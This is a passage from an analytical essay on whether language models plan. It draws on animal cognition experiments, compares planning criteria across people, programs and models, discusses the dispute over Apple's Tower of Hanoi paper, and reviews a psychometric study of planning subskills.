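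These numbers are invented, but Lind's own simulations reproduced the main patterns in both the raven study and Mulcahy and Call's ape study. Lind concluded that associative learning might fully account for both. The model leaves out that the ravens often hid the object and had to find it again, but remembering where something is doesn't require imagining its future use.

Kabadayi and Osvath had partly anticipated the objection. They argued that if the object had only a fixed value, the ravens should have picked it equally often whatever the delay. The ravens picked it over food about 74% of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes, and every time when the wait was very short. This rules out a fixed value, but the value Lind proposed grows with practice, and the short-delay experiment came last. The birds had also just walked past the box or the experimenter, which could have strengthened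 the learned response. Osvath and Kabadayi defended their interpretation again in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), but the disagreement continued.

### Tests with more than one useful object

A better control gives the subject several objects that have all been useful before, only one of which will be useful next. *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?*, from the University of St Andrews, describes such a test with children. The children learned to work one vending machine with a triangular token and another with a square one, and the researchers then removed the triangle machine. Most children aged five to seven chose the square token, but four-year-olds were just as likely to take the triangle. Four-year-olds had passed ordinary spoon tests, so the result suggested that some of those passes came from having learned to value the object.

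In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on crows, with a design they registered in advance. The group included Taylor, Suddendorf, and Nicola Clayton, who had worked on the scrub-jay study. The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a dispenser. They then learned the order of events with only the tube. A crow saw the tube for a minute, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the tube after another ten minutes.

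In the test, Boeckle and colleagues replaced the tube with the platform or the dispenser. A crow that relied on recent rewards should have taken the stick. Four of the nine crows reached the test, and three passed, with 9, 7 and 7 correct choices out of 10. The fourth scored 3, close to the 2 expected by chance. The three that passed still did better than chance when the researchers assumed the crows had considered only the three tools.

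Changing which object is useful, like renaming the actions in Blocksworld, makes a previously successful answer unreliable. The crow result is therefore stronger evidence of planning than the raven result, even though it comes from only three birds.

### Where the explanations still agree

The crow experiment rules out a general preference for one tool, but a subtler association could still explain the crows' choices. They had already learned to use the stone with the platform, so remembering the platform might make them favour the stone without any thought of using it ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely to explain the results but accept that they can't completely rule it out.

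Researchers still interpret the evidence differently. Zentall treats the jay, ape and raven studies as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The 2023 paper *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* describes a continuing debate about how far animal planning extends, how flexible it is and what mechanisms produce it.

The debate matters little to someone who judges planning by its results. For anyone who thinks planning requires simulating the future, Lind's model raises the same problem as the lookup table, but it uses a kind of learning found in real animals.

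Behavioural experiments can still provide evidence of planning. Testing food storage on a single evening ruled out the possibility that the animals had learned from recovering the food, and offering a choice between several useful tools ruled out a fixed preference for one of them. Longer delays and higher scores did less to distinguish planning from a learned preference, because a strong preference can also last overnight and produce a nearly perfect score. A behavioural test can favour planning only over explanations that predict different behaviour, so researchers have to work out those predictions first, as Amodio and colleagues did. Brea and colleagues used their simulations to propose another experiment in which their two models should give different results.

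Boeckle and colleagues also suggest an extension of the crow test. After showing a crow the apparatus, the experimenter would remove or destroy it in full view, then offer the tools and a piece of apple. A crow that had been choosing the tool because it expected to use it should now take the apple, while one that only associates the tool with the apparatus may still take the tool. The first trial would matter most, because after several trials a crow could learn from experience to take the apple.

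## Which criteria people would fail

Psychologists disagree about whether ravens plan, but nobody doubts that people do. A criterion that most people would fail can't be a good definition of planning, though it may still be useful for choosing software.

### Eight cases compared

In the table below, the complete planning program searches systematically and, given enough time and memory, would solve any solvable classical problem. The lookup table contains a correct plan for every Blocksworld problem with up to five blocks. The fixed policy is the standard Blocksworld recipe. "Partial" means a case meets the criterion only on some problems or meets only a weaker version of it.

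| Case | Reliable valid plans | Guarantees | Unfamiliar problems | Searching ahead | Fitting steps to a goal | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Pass | Fail | Partial | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Expert | Pass | Fail | Partial | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete planning program | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Lookup table | Partial | Partial | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail |
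| Fixed policy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| Language model answering directly | Partial | Fail | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Fail |
| Reasoning model | Pass | Fail | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reasoning model with a verifier | Pass | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The entries for valid plans apply only to small problems, since even the best planning programs fail on many large ones. The line between a pass and a partial is also somewhat arbitrary, and a stricter judge could rate both people and the best model that answered directly as partial. About 78% of people solved a small Blocksworld problem, while *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the model solved 62.6% of such problems.

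By the guarantee criterion, a lookup table does better than a chess grandmaster, which seems odd. A correct lookup table is both sound and complete within its range, and the Blocksworld recipe also comes with a proof that it works.

The lookup table also partly meets the criterion of fitting steps to a goal. If someone changes the goal, the program reads a different entry, and the first action may change too. That nearly satisfies a definition that only requires some representation of the goal to shape the earlier steps. A critic can fairly object that whoever filled in the table, not the program, fitted the steps to the goal.

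Evidence is mixed on whether models that answer directly can solve unfamiliar problems. None of those tested in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* solved even 5% of Mystery Blocksworld, but in a later study, Qwen 2.5-72B solved some Blocksworld problems with meaningless names. Nobody has shown whether such models search internally on planning problems. The clearest evidence that reasoning models search comes from small models that researchers trained to backtrack.

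The commitment entries for the last two rows assume that the model acts on its plan. If it only prints the plan, it fails the commitment criterion, as the planning program does, because it adopts no aim.

### The versions that exclude people

People meet the criterion of producing valid plans as long as the problems are small or familiar. Almost everyone would fail if it required working out correct plans for hundreds of blocks by hand.

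Requiring guarantees excludes nearly everyone. Someone who knows the Blocksworld recipe can be certain that it works and still write down the wrong block. Completeness is even harder for people to meet, because they get tired and give up on problems that have solutions.

Everyone would fail a criterion that requires exhaustive search. Ten blocks have about 59 million possible arrangements, so a person who considered one every second, without sleeping, would need almost two years. Hardly anyone would fail a criterion that requires only selective lookahead. Players in the four-in-a-row study seemed to look a few moves ahead along promising lines, which is enough to count as planning under that criterion.

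People cope with many unfamiliar problems, but planning equally well after everything is renamed is much harder. eggsyntax (2024) argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that a person would find the version of Blocksworld with random names nearly incomprehensible. The version with misleading names also works against English grammar, with objects that "feast" other objects. eggsyntax's guess is plausible, but Valmeekam and colleagues gave their human participants only the ordinary version. The closest evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi puzzles, where changing the story could double the time people needed. Requiring that a planner's performance not depend on names at all would therefore exclude many people, at least without pen and paper.

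Anyone who can buy ingredients before cooking meets the criterion of fitting steps to a goal. People also meet the commitment criterion, even though they often break resolutions. On Bratman's view, someone who drops a plan for no reason is still a planner, but one who reasons badly.

### Who has made the comparison with people

Valmeekam and colleagues compared language models with people on tasks that people are "generally quite good at", and took their participants' higher scores as confirmation that the models couldn't plan.

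Other writers have used the comparison with people to defend the models, arguing that if a failure shows that a model can't reason, the same failure should show that a person can't. The blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* made an early version of this argument against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. Marcus had inferred from GPT's absurd mistakes that it had no model of the world. The post replied that people also only approximate such a model, and described asking a five-year-old Marcus's questions.

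The argument became more prominent in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and found that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs take at least 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disc tower in fewer than 80% of attempts and the eight-disc tower in almost none.

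In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) of the evaluation group METR replied that a person would do no better. Chan almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves without an error and would write a program instead. "By the paper's logic," Chan wrote, "I lack 'generalizable reasoning.'" Chan also reran the puzzle. With nine or more discs, Claude wrote that the solution was too long to list, gave the correct algorithm, and then filled in a wrong answer without working through it. So at least some of the collapse was closer to a refusal than to a failed attempt.

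In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus accepted that many people fail with eight discs, but denied that this excuses the models. He quoted Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of the Apple paper, who said that the argument had never been that people have no limits. Mirzadeh pointed out that giving the models the algorithm hadn't helped them. Chan argues that it didn't help because the models already knew the algorithm and had trouble carrying it out hundreds of times.

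These models are now well out of date. GPT-5 has since written a valid plan of 1,729 steps for running an elevator, which few people could do by hand.

### People can check their work

Defenders of the stricter criteria could argue that people can check a plan even when they don't bother to. Someone with pen and paper can draw the blocks after each action and notice that A is still under C. Kambhampati requires something similar of anyone who uses a shortcut, and in 2024 he saw no reason to assume that language models could correct their own guesses as people sometimes do.

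This is a good defence of people, but it now applies to many models too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a student who can't solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper. They regard a model's intermediate text as a comparable aid. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, did much better on small Blocksworld problems when it checked its plans by writing out every state. So a model that has to answer at once is roughly like a person without paper.

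The reply could still exclude systems that can check but don't. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that agents often attempted impossible actions without inspecting the current state, even though they could have. But some people in the Blocksworld study also submitted impossible plans, despite the bonus for a valid one.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in practice. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of anxiety, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Someone defending a criterion that people fail can therefore say that people have the competence to plan and that their mistakes are lapses of performance.

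*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to discount people's errors but count those of models. One reason to treat them differently, according to Marcus, is that people often fail for lack of memory, while a model has gigabytes of it. But a computer's storage isn't the same as what a model can keep track of while it writes, and some models in the Apple study couldn't have fitted the longest solutions into their output.

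Unequal test conditions can also make a model look less competent than it is. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching subjects with distant verbs. The people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

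One reasonable way to tell a lapse of performance from a lack of competence is to remove the suspected obstacle, such as limited memory, limited time or confusing wording, and see whether performance improves. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the hardest Petri-net questions when it had more time to reason, so its lower score understated its competence. GPT-4's failures are harder to attribute to such obstacles, because none of the prompts that Valmeekam and colleagues tried raised its score on ordinary Blocksworld much above a third.

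The distinction does not excuse every failure. A lookup table that can't solve a six-block problem still can't solve it with more time. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf would not call a model competent at addition if it had only memorised a huge list of sums. They would call it competent if it had learned a general method, even one that no person uses.

### A standard for tools

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answers the comparison with people more directly: "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't." Calculators don't make arithmetic errors, and conventional programs solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. If a calculator did get a sum wrong, the fact that people make the same mistake would not excuse it.

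Marcus's reply is the only one of the three that doesn't also help the case for language models, because it sets a standard without reference to what people can do. That standard is the right one for deciding which system to buy. But a calculator that sometimes gets a sum wrong still calculates, though badly, and by the same reasoning an unreliable planning system may still plan. If Marcus's standard decided what counts as planning, it would exclude people too, unless "planning" meant something different for people than for machines.

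Chan also asks why anyone should test the model without its tools, since a model that can run code can write a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, as Chan would. Marcus accepts that this sometimes works, but sees it as vindicating his view that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code. He compares the model to a student who uses software in a calculus exam, where the teacher wants to see what the student understands. That is a fair point about exams, but Marcus is then no longer applying the standard for tools, since someone who only wants the answer doesn't care whether the student used software.

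### What would make a criterion principled

Three tests seem reasonable.

- The criterion should apply to people and to established planning programs without special excuses for either.
- It should help to explain or predict when a system will succeed and when it will fail.
- Nobody should have chosen it after seeing which systems would pass.

Accepting people as planners doesn't mean that every planner has to work as people do. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using human abilities as a starting point for research, not as a necessary condition. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, also warns against judging other systems by an exaggerated picture of human ability. He gives the example of critics who say that "real" learning requires demonstrations based on formal definitions, a standard by which children don't really learn to walk.

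These scores use the most defensible version of each criterion.

| Criterion | Fits people and planning programs | Explains or predicts success | Chosen before the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable valid plans | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Guarantees | No | Partly | Yes |
| Coping with unfamiliar problems | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Selective search or lookahead | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Fitting steps to a goal | Yes | Partly | Partly |
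| Commitment | Partly | Partly | Yes |

A record of valid plans predicts success on similar problems but doesn't explain it. Someone who cares only about results might reasonably score such a record higher, since they need only a good prediction.

Guarantees do worst on the first test because they exclude people and some successful planning programs. They have some value as predictors. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compared programs written by language models with conventional planning programs on ten domains, and concluded that soundness is important for performance but completeness isn't always necessary. A planning researcher who regards software as the standard and people as rough approximations to it would score guarantees higher.

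Critics were asking for guarantees before models improved. Kambhampati and colleagues did so in their 2024 position paper, before o1-preview came out, and planning researchers have cared about soundness for decades. Valmeekam and colleagues did put more weight on cost and guarantees after o1-preview did much better than earlier models on both versions of Blocksworld.

Success on unfamiliar problems is a good sign that a system will cope with the next new one. Researchers used renaming to test planning programs in 1998, long before anyone used it on language models. But if researchers build later tests only from problems that current models fail, and replace those problems once models succeed, no system could ever pass. Buckner calls this kind of pattern "constantly shifting goalposts".

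Selective search scores best overall. It fits people and the established planning programs, and Newell and Simon were already studying it in the 1950s. It also helps explain why extra time is useful on some problems and why rushing into half of a goal can backfire. But a system can solve Blocksworld without search, so a judge who gives more weight to such cases would score selective search lower.

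Results can also lead researchers to choose a criterion that models meet. The idea of working towards a goal is old, but the precise definitions used for language models come from researchers who wrote them in 2025 and 2026, while looking for planning in those models. That is a reason to examine the definitions carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Commitment explains why people follow through and why they don't reconsider everything each morning. It does little to show whether their plans will work. Requiring it also excludes programs that only print a plan, such as Fast Downward, and anyone who thinks Fast Downward is planning will count this against the criterion. Bratman could answer that the program produces plans without having any, and reasonable people could accept either description.

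## Whether the dispute is only about a word

Most planning researchers say that Fast Downward plans, and someone who follows Bratman says that it doesn't, but they agree about everything the program does. They seem to disagree only about the word "plan". Much of the argument over whether language models plan might be like this.

William James gave the best-known example of a dispute that is only about a word. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps the trunk between them by moving too. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means, so the dispute ends once people distinguish the two meanings. He does go round it if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel's belly always faces him.

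### Banning the word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. His test for such disputes works like this:

1. Ban the word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a claim that the parties can state without it, still disagree about, and would have to settle as part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a claim, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If there isn't, it is probably verbal.

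Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own label when people argue about what something is. Suppose one person defines freedom as being able to do what one wants, and another defines it as being the ultimate source of one's choices. Call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. If the two still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their dispute is not only about the word "freedom".

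The test may not work for some words, because they are so basic that people can't express a genuine disagreement without them. Chalmers suggests "ought" and "conscious" as examples. "Plan" doesn't seem to be one, since all six criteria can be stated without it. But someone who thinks that a planner must consciously imagine the future would soon need the word "conscious", perhaps especially in an argument about ravens.

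### The main claims without "plan"

The table applies the test to some of the main disagreements.

| Dispute | The same claims without "plan" | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't plan because nothing guarantees their answers, or can because they usually succeed | Models offer no guarantee, and the best ones often produce valid sequences of actions | Nothing |
| Fast Downward does or doesn't plan | It computes sequences of actions and adopts no aims | Nothing |
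| Following the Blocksworld recipe is or isn't planning | The recipe works without comparing alternatives | Nothing |
| Models can or can't plan far ahead | Their success does or doesn't collapse as problems get longer | A factual question |
| Models plan or only recall | They do or don't solve problems with unfamiliar names and rules | A factual question |
| Models can or can't judge their own plans | They do or don't reject invalid sequences and accept valid ones | A factual question |
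| Models do or don't plan their rhymes | A representation of the ending does or doesn't shape the words before it | A factual question |

Researchers can investigate the last four rows without defining planning, and they have already made progress. For instance, they have shown that renaming everything no longer makes the best models fail.

Studies disagree about whether models plan rhymes partly because they define planning differently and partly because the models seem to differ. Chalmers's labels can separate two senses of the word. Let planning₁ mean reliably producing valid plans, and planning₂ mean representing a later word in a way that shapes the earlier ones. Nainani and colleagues found cases where Gemma-2-2B wrote towards an incorrect answer, or chose wrongly among several candidates. These are cases of planning₂ that would not help the model produce valid plans. On small problems,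 the random generator with a verifier does planning₁ without planning₂, because it reliably returns valid plans but the part that proposes actions never uses the goal.

Avoiding the word "planning" can also make a negative result clearer. The smallest models in Hanna and Ameisen's study always wrote "a", even when the intended noun was "accountant". When the researchers supplied the right article, even small models produced the intended noun moderately often. So they could often find the noun, but the noun didn't affect which article they chose.

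Chalmers points out that people can also agree in words alone. Someone impressed by the rabbit couplet and someone impressed by the competition scores may both say that language models plan, without noticing that they believe different things.

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, calling a dispute merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof when it implies that careful people are arguing about nothing. Here that diagnosis would be right about only the first three rows of the table. How much of the dispute is verbal also varies from person to person. Better scores should change the mind of a critic who expected models to fail on renamed problems, but not the mind of one who only ever wanted a guarantee.

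### Whether the choice of word still matters

A verbal dispute can have serious consequences. Chalmers mentions contracts, and words such as "torture" that carry a moral judgement. If a hospital buys software that the vendor promises can "plan" bed moves, a court may have to decide what the promise meant. More often, the word will affect how much people trust a system. Depending on whether managers read that language models can plan, they may skip a verifier or never try a model that would have done the job.

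The word can mislead researchers too. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticised the habit of giving parts of a program flattering names. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone can be persuaded that it understands anything. Likewise, an agent's "planner" may be only a prompt that asks for a list of steps. In Oota and colleagues' experiments, writing such a list made little difference by itself.

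The obvious reply is that these are reasons to say something more precise. "It solved 245 of 360 new tasks at the first attempt, so check every plan" gives the manager much more information than "it can plan". Whether experts say a model can plan is also a poor guide to what they recommend. Kambhampati's group and the competition study that Seipp worked on have nearly opposite headlines, but Kambhampati and Seipp both recommend pairing the model with conventional software.

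Precise descriptions are long, though, so people will keep using the word "planning". It is still worth arguing about what the word should mean, as long as everyone recognises that they are choosing a definition. Chalmers sees the argument over whether Pluto is a planet this way. The astronomers knew what Pluto was like and had to decide which use of "planet" would serve them best.

### Replacing a vague concept for a purpose

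The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of choice explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the 2006 definition of "planet" is a simple example. It requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet under this definition, and the other eight planets kept theirs.

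Carnap wanted a concept's replacement to be similar to the original, exact, fruitful (roughly, useful for stating general laws) and, after that, as simple as possible. Similarity can give way to the other aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* notes that whales once counted as fish, and that biologists found it more useful to exclude them. So a definition of planning can leave out something people used to call planning without being wrong, but one that left out nearly all human planning would hardly be similar enough.

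A single word may need several replacements. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean either of two things:

- *H* is now likely, so P(*H* | *E*) is above some threshold.
- *H* is more likely than before, so P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*).

A clue that raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 1% to 10% confirms it in the sense of making it more probable, but not in the sense of making it highly probable. Mixing the two senses can lead to the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other. Mixing senses of "planner" can cause a similar error. "A planner finds a plan whenever one exists" is true of a complete search program, and "people are planners" is true in the everyday sense. Together, these statements falsely imply that people find a plan whenever one exists.

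Carnap also observed that scientific concepts often develop from a category ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer") and then to a number (25 degrees). Planning might get a number too, such as the plan length at which a system's success rate falls to half. For Gemini 3 Pro, that length would be roughly 500 steps on Bohnet and colleagues' tower problems. But no single length summarizes its results on the graph-puzzle versions, where it failed a short problem and solved a very long one. The number may be useful for one type of problem in one wording, but it would be a poor measure of planning in general.

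Peter Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because the original wording was vague. Strawson's objection has some force here, since a person who wonders whether a model deliberates won't find out from its success rate. But Carnap's method allows several replacements for the same concept, so this person can use a different one, such as whether the model represents several courses of action and chooses between them by their predicted results.

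### Whether planning is one ability

Performance on planning problems may depend on several abilities, in which case people have more to settle than which ability to call planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) using ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions across 13 domains, split into eight subtasks of 130 questions each.

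The table gives an example of each subtask, from either the three-block problem or a delivery problem. The last column shows how often Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly when it reasoned first.

| Subtask | Example of an answer | Main difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | Unstack C from A; pick up B | Single steps | 39.2% |
| Give an action's effects | After unstacking C, the hand holds C and A is clear | Single steps | 76.2% |
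| Find a plan's first faulty step | Picking up A while C is on it | Single steps | 93.1% |
| Choose a useful next action | Unstack C from A | A mixture | not given |
| Simplify a plan | Leave out moving A onto B and back | Neither | not given |
| Name a fact that can never hold | The plane is at a place with no airport | What is reachable | 56.9% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | Unload the plane there | What is reachable | 6.9% |
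| Name a fact every valid plan must bring about | A is clear | What is reachable | 53.8% |

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite. The models answered directly, reasoned first, or worked as agents that kept notes in files. The researchers then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. With a single ability θ and a difficulty *b*, the probability of a correct answer is

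*p* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

With two abilities, strength in one might make up for weakness in the other:

*p* = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − *d*), where *d* is the question's overall difficulty.

Or a correct answer might need both:

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

Suppose a model's first ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 3 and its second falls short by 2. If strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in the other, the margins add up to 1 and the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If it needs both abilities, its chance is 95% × 12%, or about 11%, and no improvement in the first ability can raise it above 12%.

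The version with two abilities, both necessary, fitted best after a penalty for complexity.

| Statistical model | Penalised misfit (BIC, lower is better) | Held-out answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,460 | 84.7% |
| Two that can compensate | 23,462 | 84.7% |
| Two that are both necessary | 21,408 | 86.1% |
| Four that are all necessary | 25,632 | 86.3% |

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second, structural enumeration, means working out what can be reached and what every plan must pass through. Only the first clearly improved with size and reasoning. The table shows the estimated change in each ability on the θ scale.

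| Change | Single steps | What is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, per unit of log size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning before answering | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Working with notes in files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

In one failure, an agent had to name an impossible action and chose a flight between two airports, which the plane could have made immediately. The agent correctly applied the rule that flights need an airport at each end, but it inferred which places had airports from where the plane was parked instead of using the list in the problem.

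The models had particular trouble finding answers for themselves. On the subtask about impossible actions, models that reasoned first chose the right answer from four options 69% of the time, but produced one without the options less than 3% of the time. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable facts, its score on the corresponding subtask rose from about 55% to 70%, whereas a partial list lowered it to 37%. The model scored 35% when it had to write a program to work out the list itself, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly.

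This is reasonable evidence that one score can hide different strengths, but the case for exactly two abilities is weaker. Adding the second ability improved the predictions by only 1.4 percentage points, and the comparison used just 27 combinations of model and working method. Huang and colleagues also accept that the benchmark's division into subtasks may have contributed to the result.

The second ability is also hard to interpret. Listing the actions possible now requires no thought about distant states, yet it required more of the second ability than naming a fact that can never hold. The second ability may partly reflect how well the model produces complete answers without help. Both abilities improved when the model analysed its failures and tried again, and its score on facts that every plan must bring about rose from 54% to 65%. The list of reachable facts had not helped at all on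 that subtask.

The largest limitation is the choice of models, which had between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters and included no leading commercial system. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently, and PetriBench provides some evidence that they do. It includes questions about what a system of rules can ever reach, and extra reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score on its hardest level. That score also covers other types of question, and the format may have made the questions easier, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it would be rash to assume that the second ability doesn't improve in frontier models.

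### Several axes instead of one verdict

Another approach is to describe planning along several axes instead of asking whether a system plans. The axes in this table mostly concern how a system plans, and the examples come from earlier experiments.

| Axis | Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet | Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld | A Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead? | One line | Hundreds of actions | Up to about 50 steps |
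| How specific? | A particular word | Every action | A direction for each square |
| Are there alternatives? | Two candidate words, with no sign of a comparison | Unknown | Competing routes that suppress each other |
| How much do steps depend on earlier ones? | A little | Heavily | Heavily |
| Where is the plan? | In the activations | In the text, and perhaps the activations | In the activations |
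| Does it last? | Unknown beyond the line | The model only has to write it down | The network can revise it during play |

A description like this lets someone say that Haiku's planning is specific but short without first deciding whether it counts as planning. It also shows where evidence is missing, such as on whether Gemini compares alternatives.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues do something similar for behaviour, matching each ability that people attribute to agents with something measurable. They measure keeping track of the situation by checking whether every action was possible, and self-correction by checking whether an agent fails less often than the same model without it. These measures can give quite different results for the same models. Their best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance, but no agent solved more than 40% when it acted step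 by step. The agents had enough turns to read the task, work out a whole plan and then carry it out, so the lower scores came from how they worked and not from harder problems.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the axes. Some may overlap, since a plan that extends further ahead usually has more steps that depend on one another. With Huang and colleagues' method, researchers could score many systems on every axis and see which scores rise and fall together. They could probably merge axes whose scores always did so.
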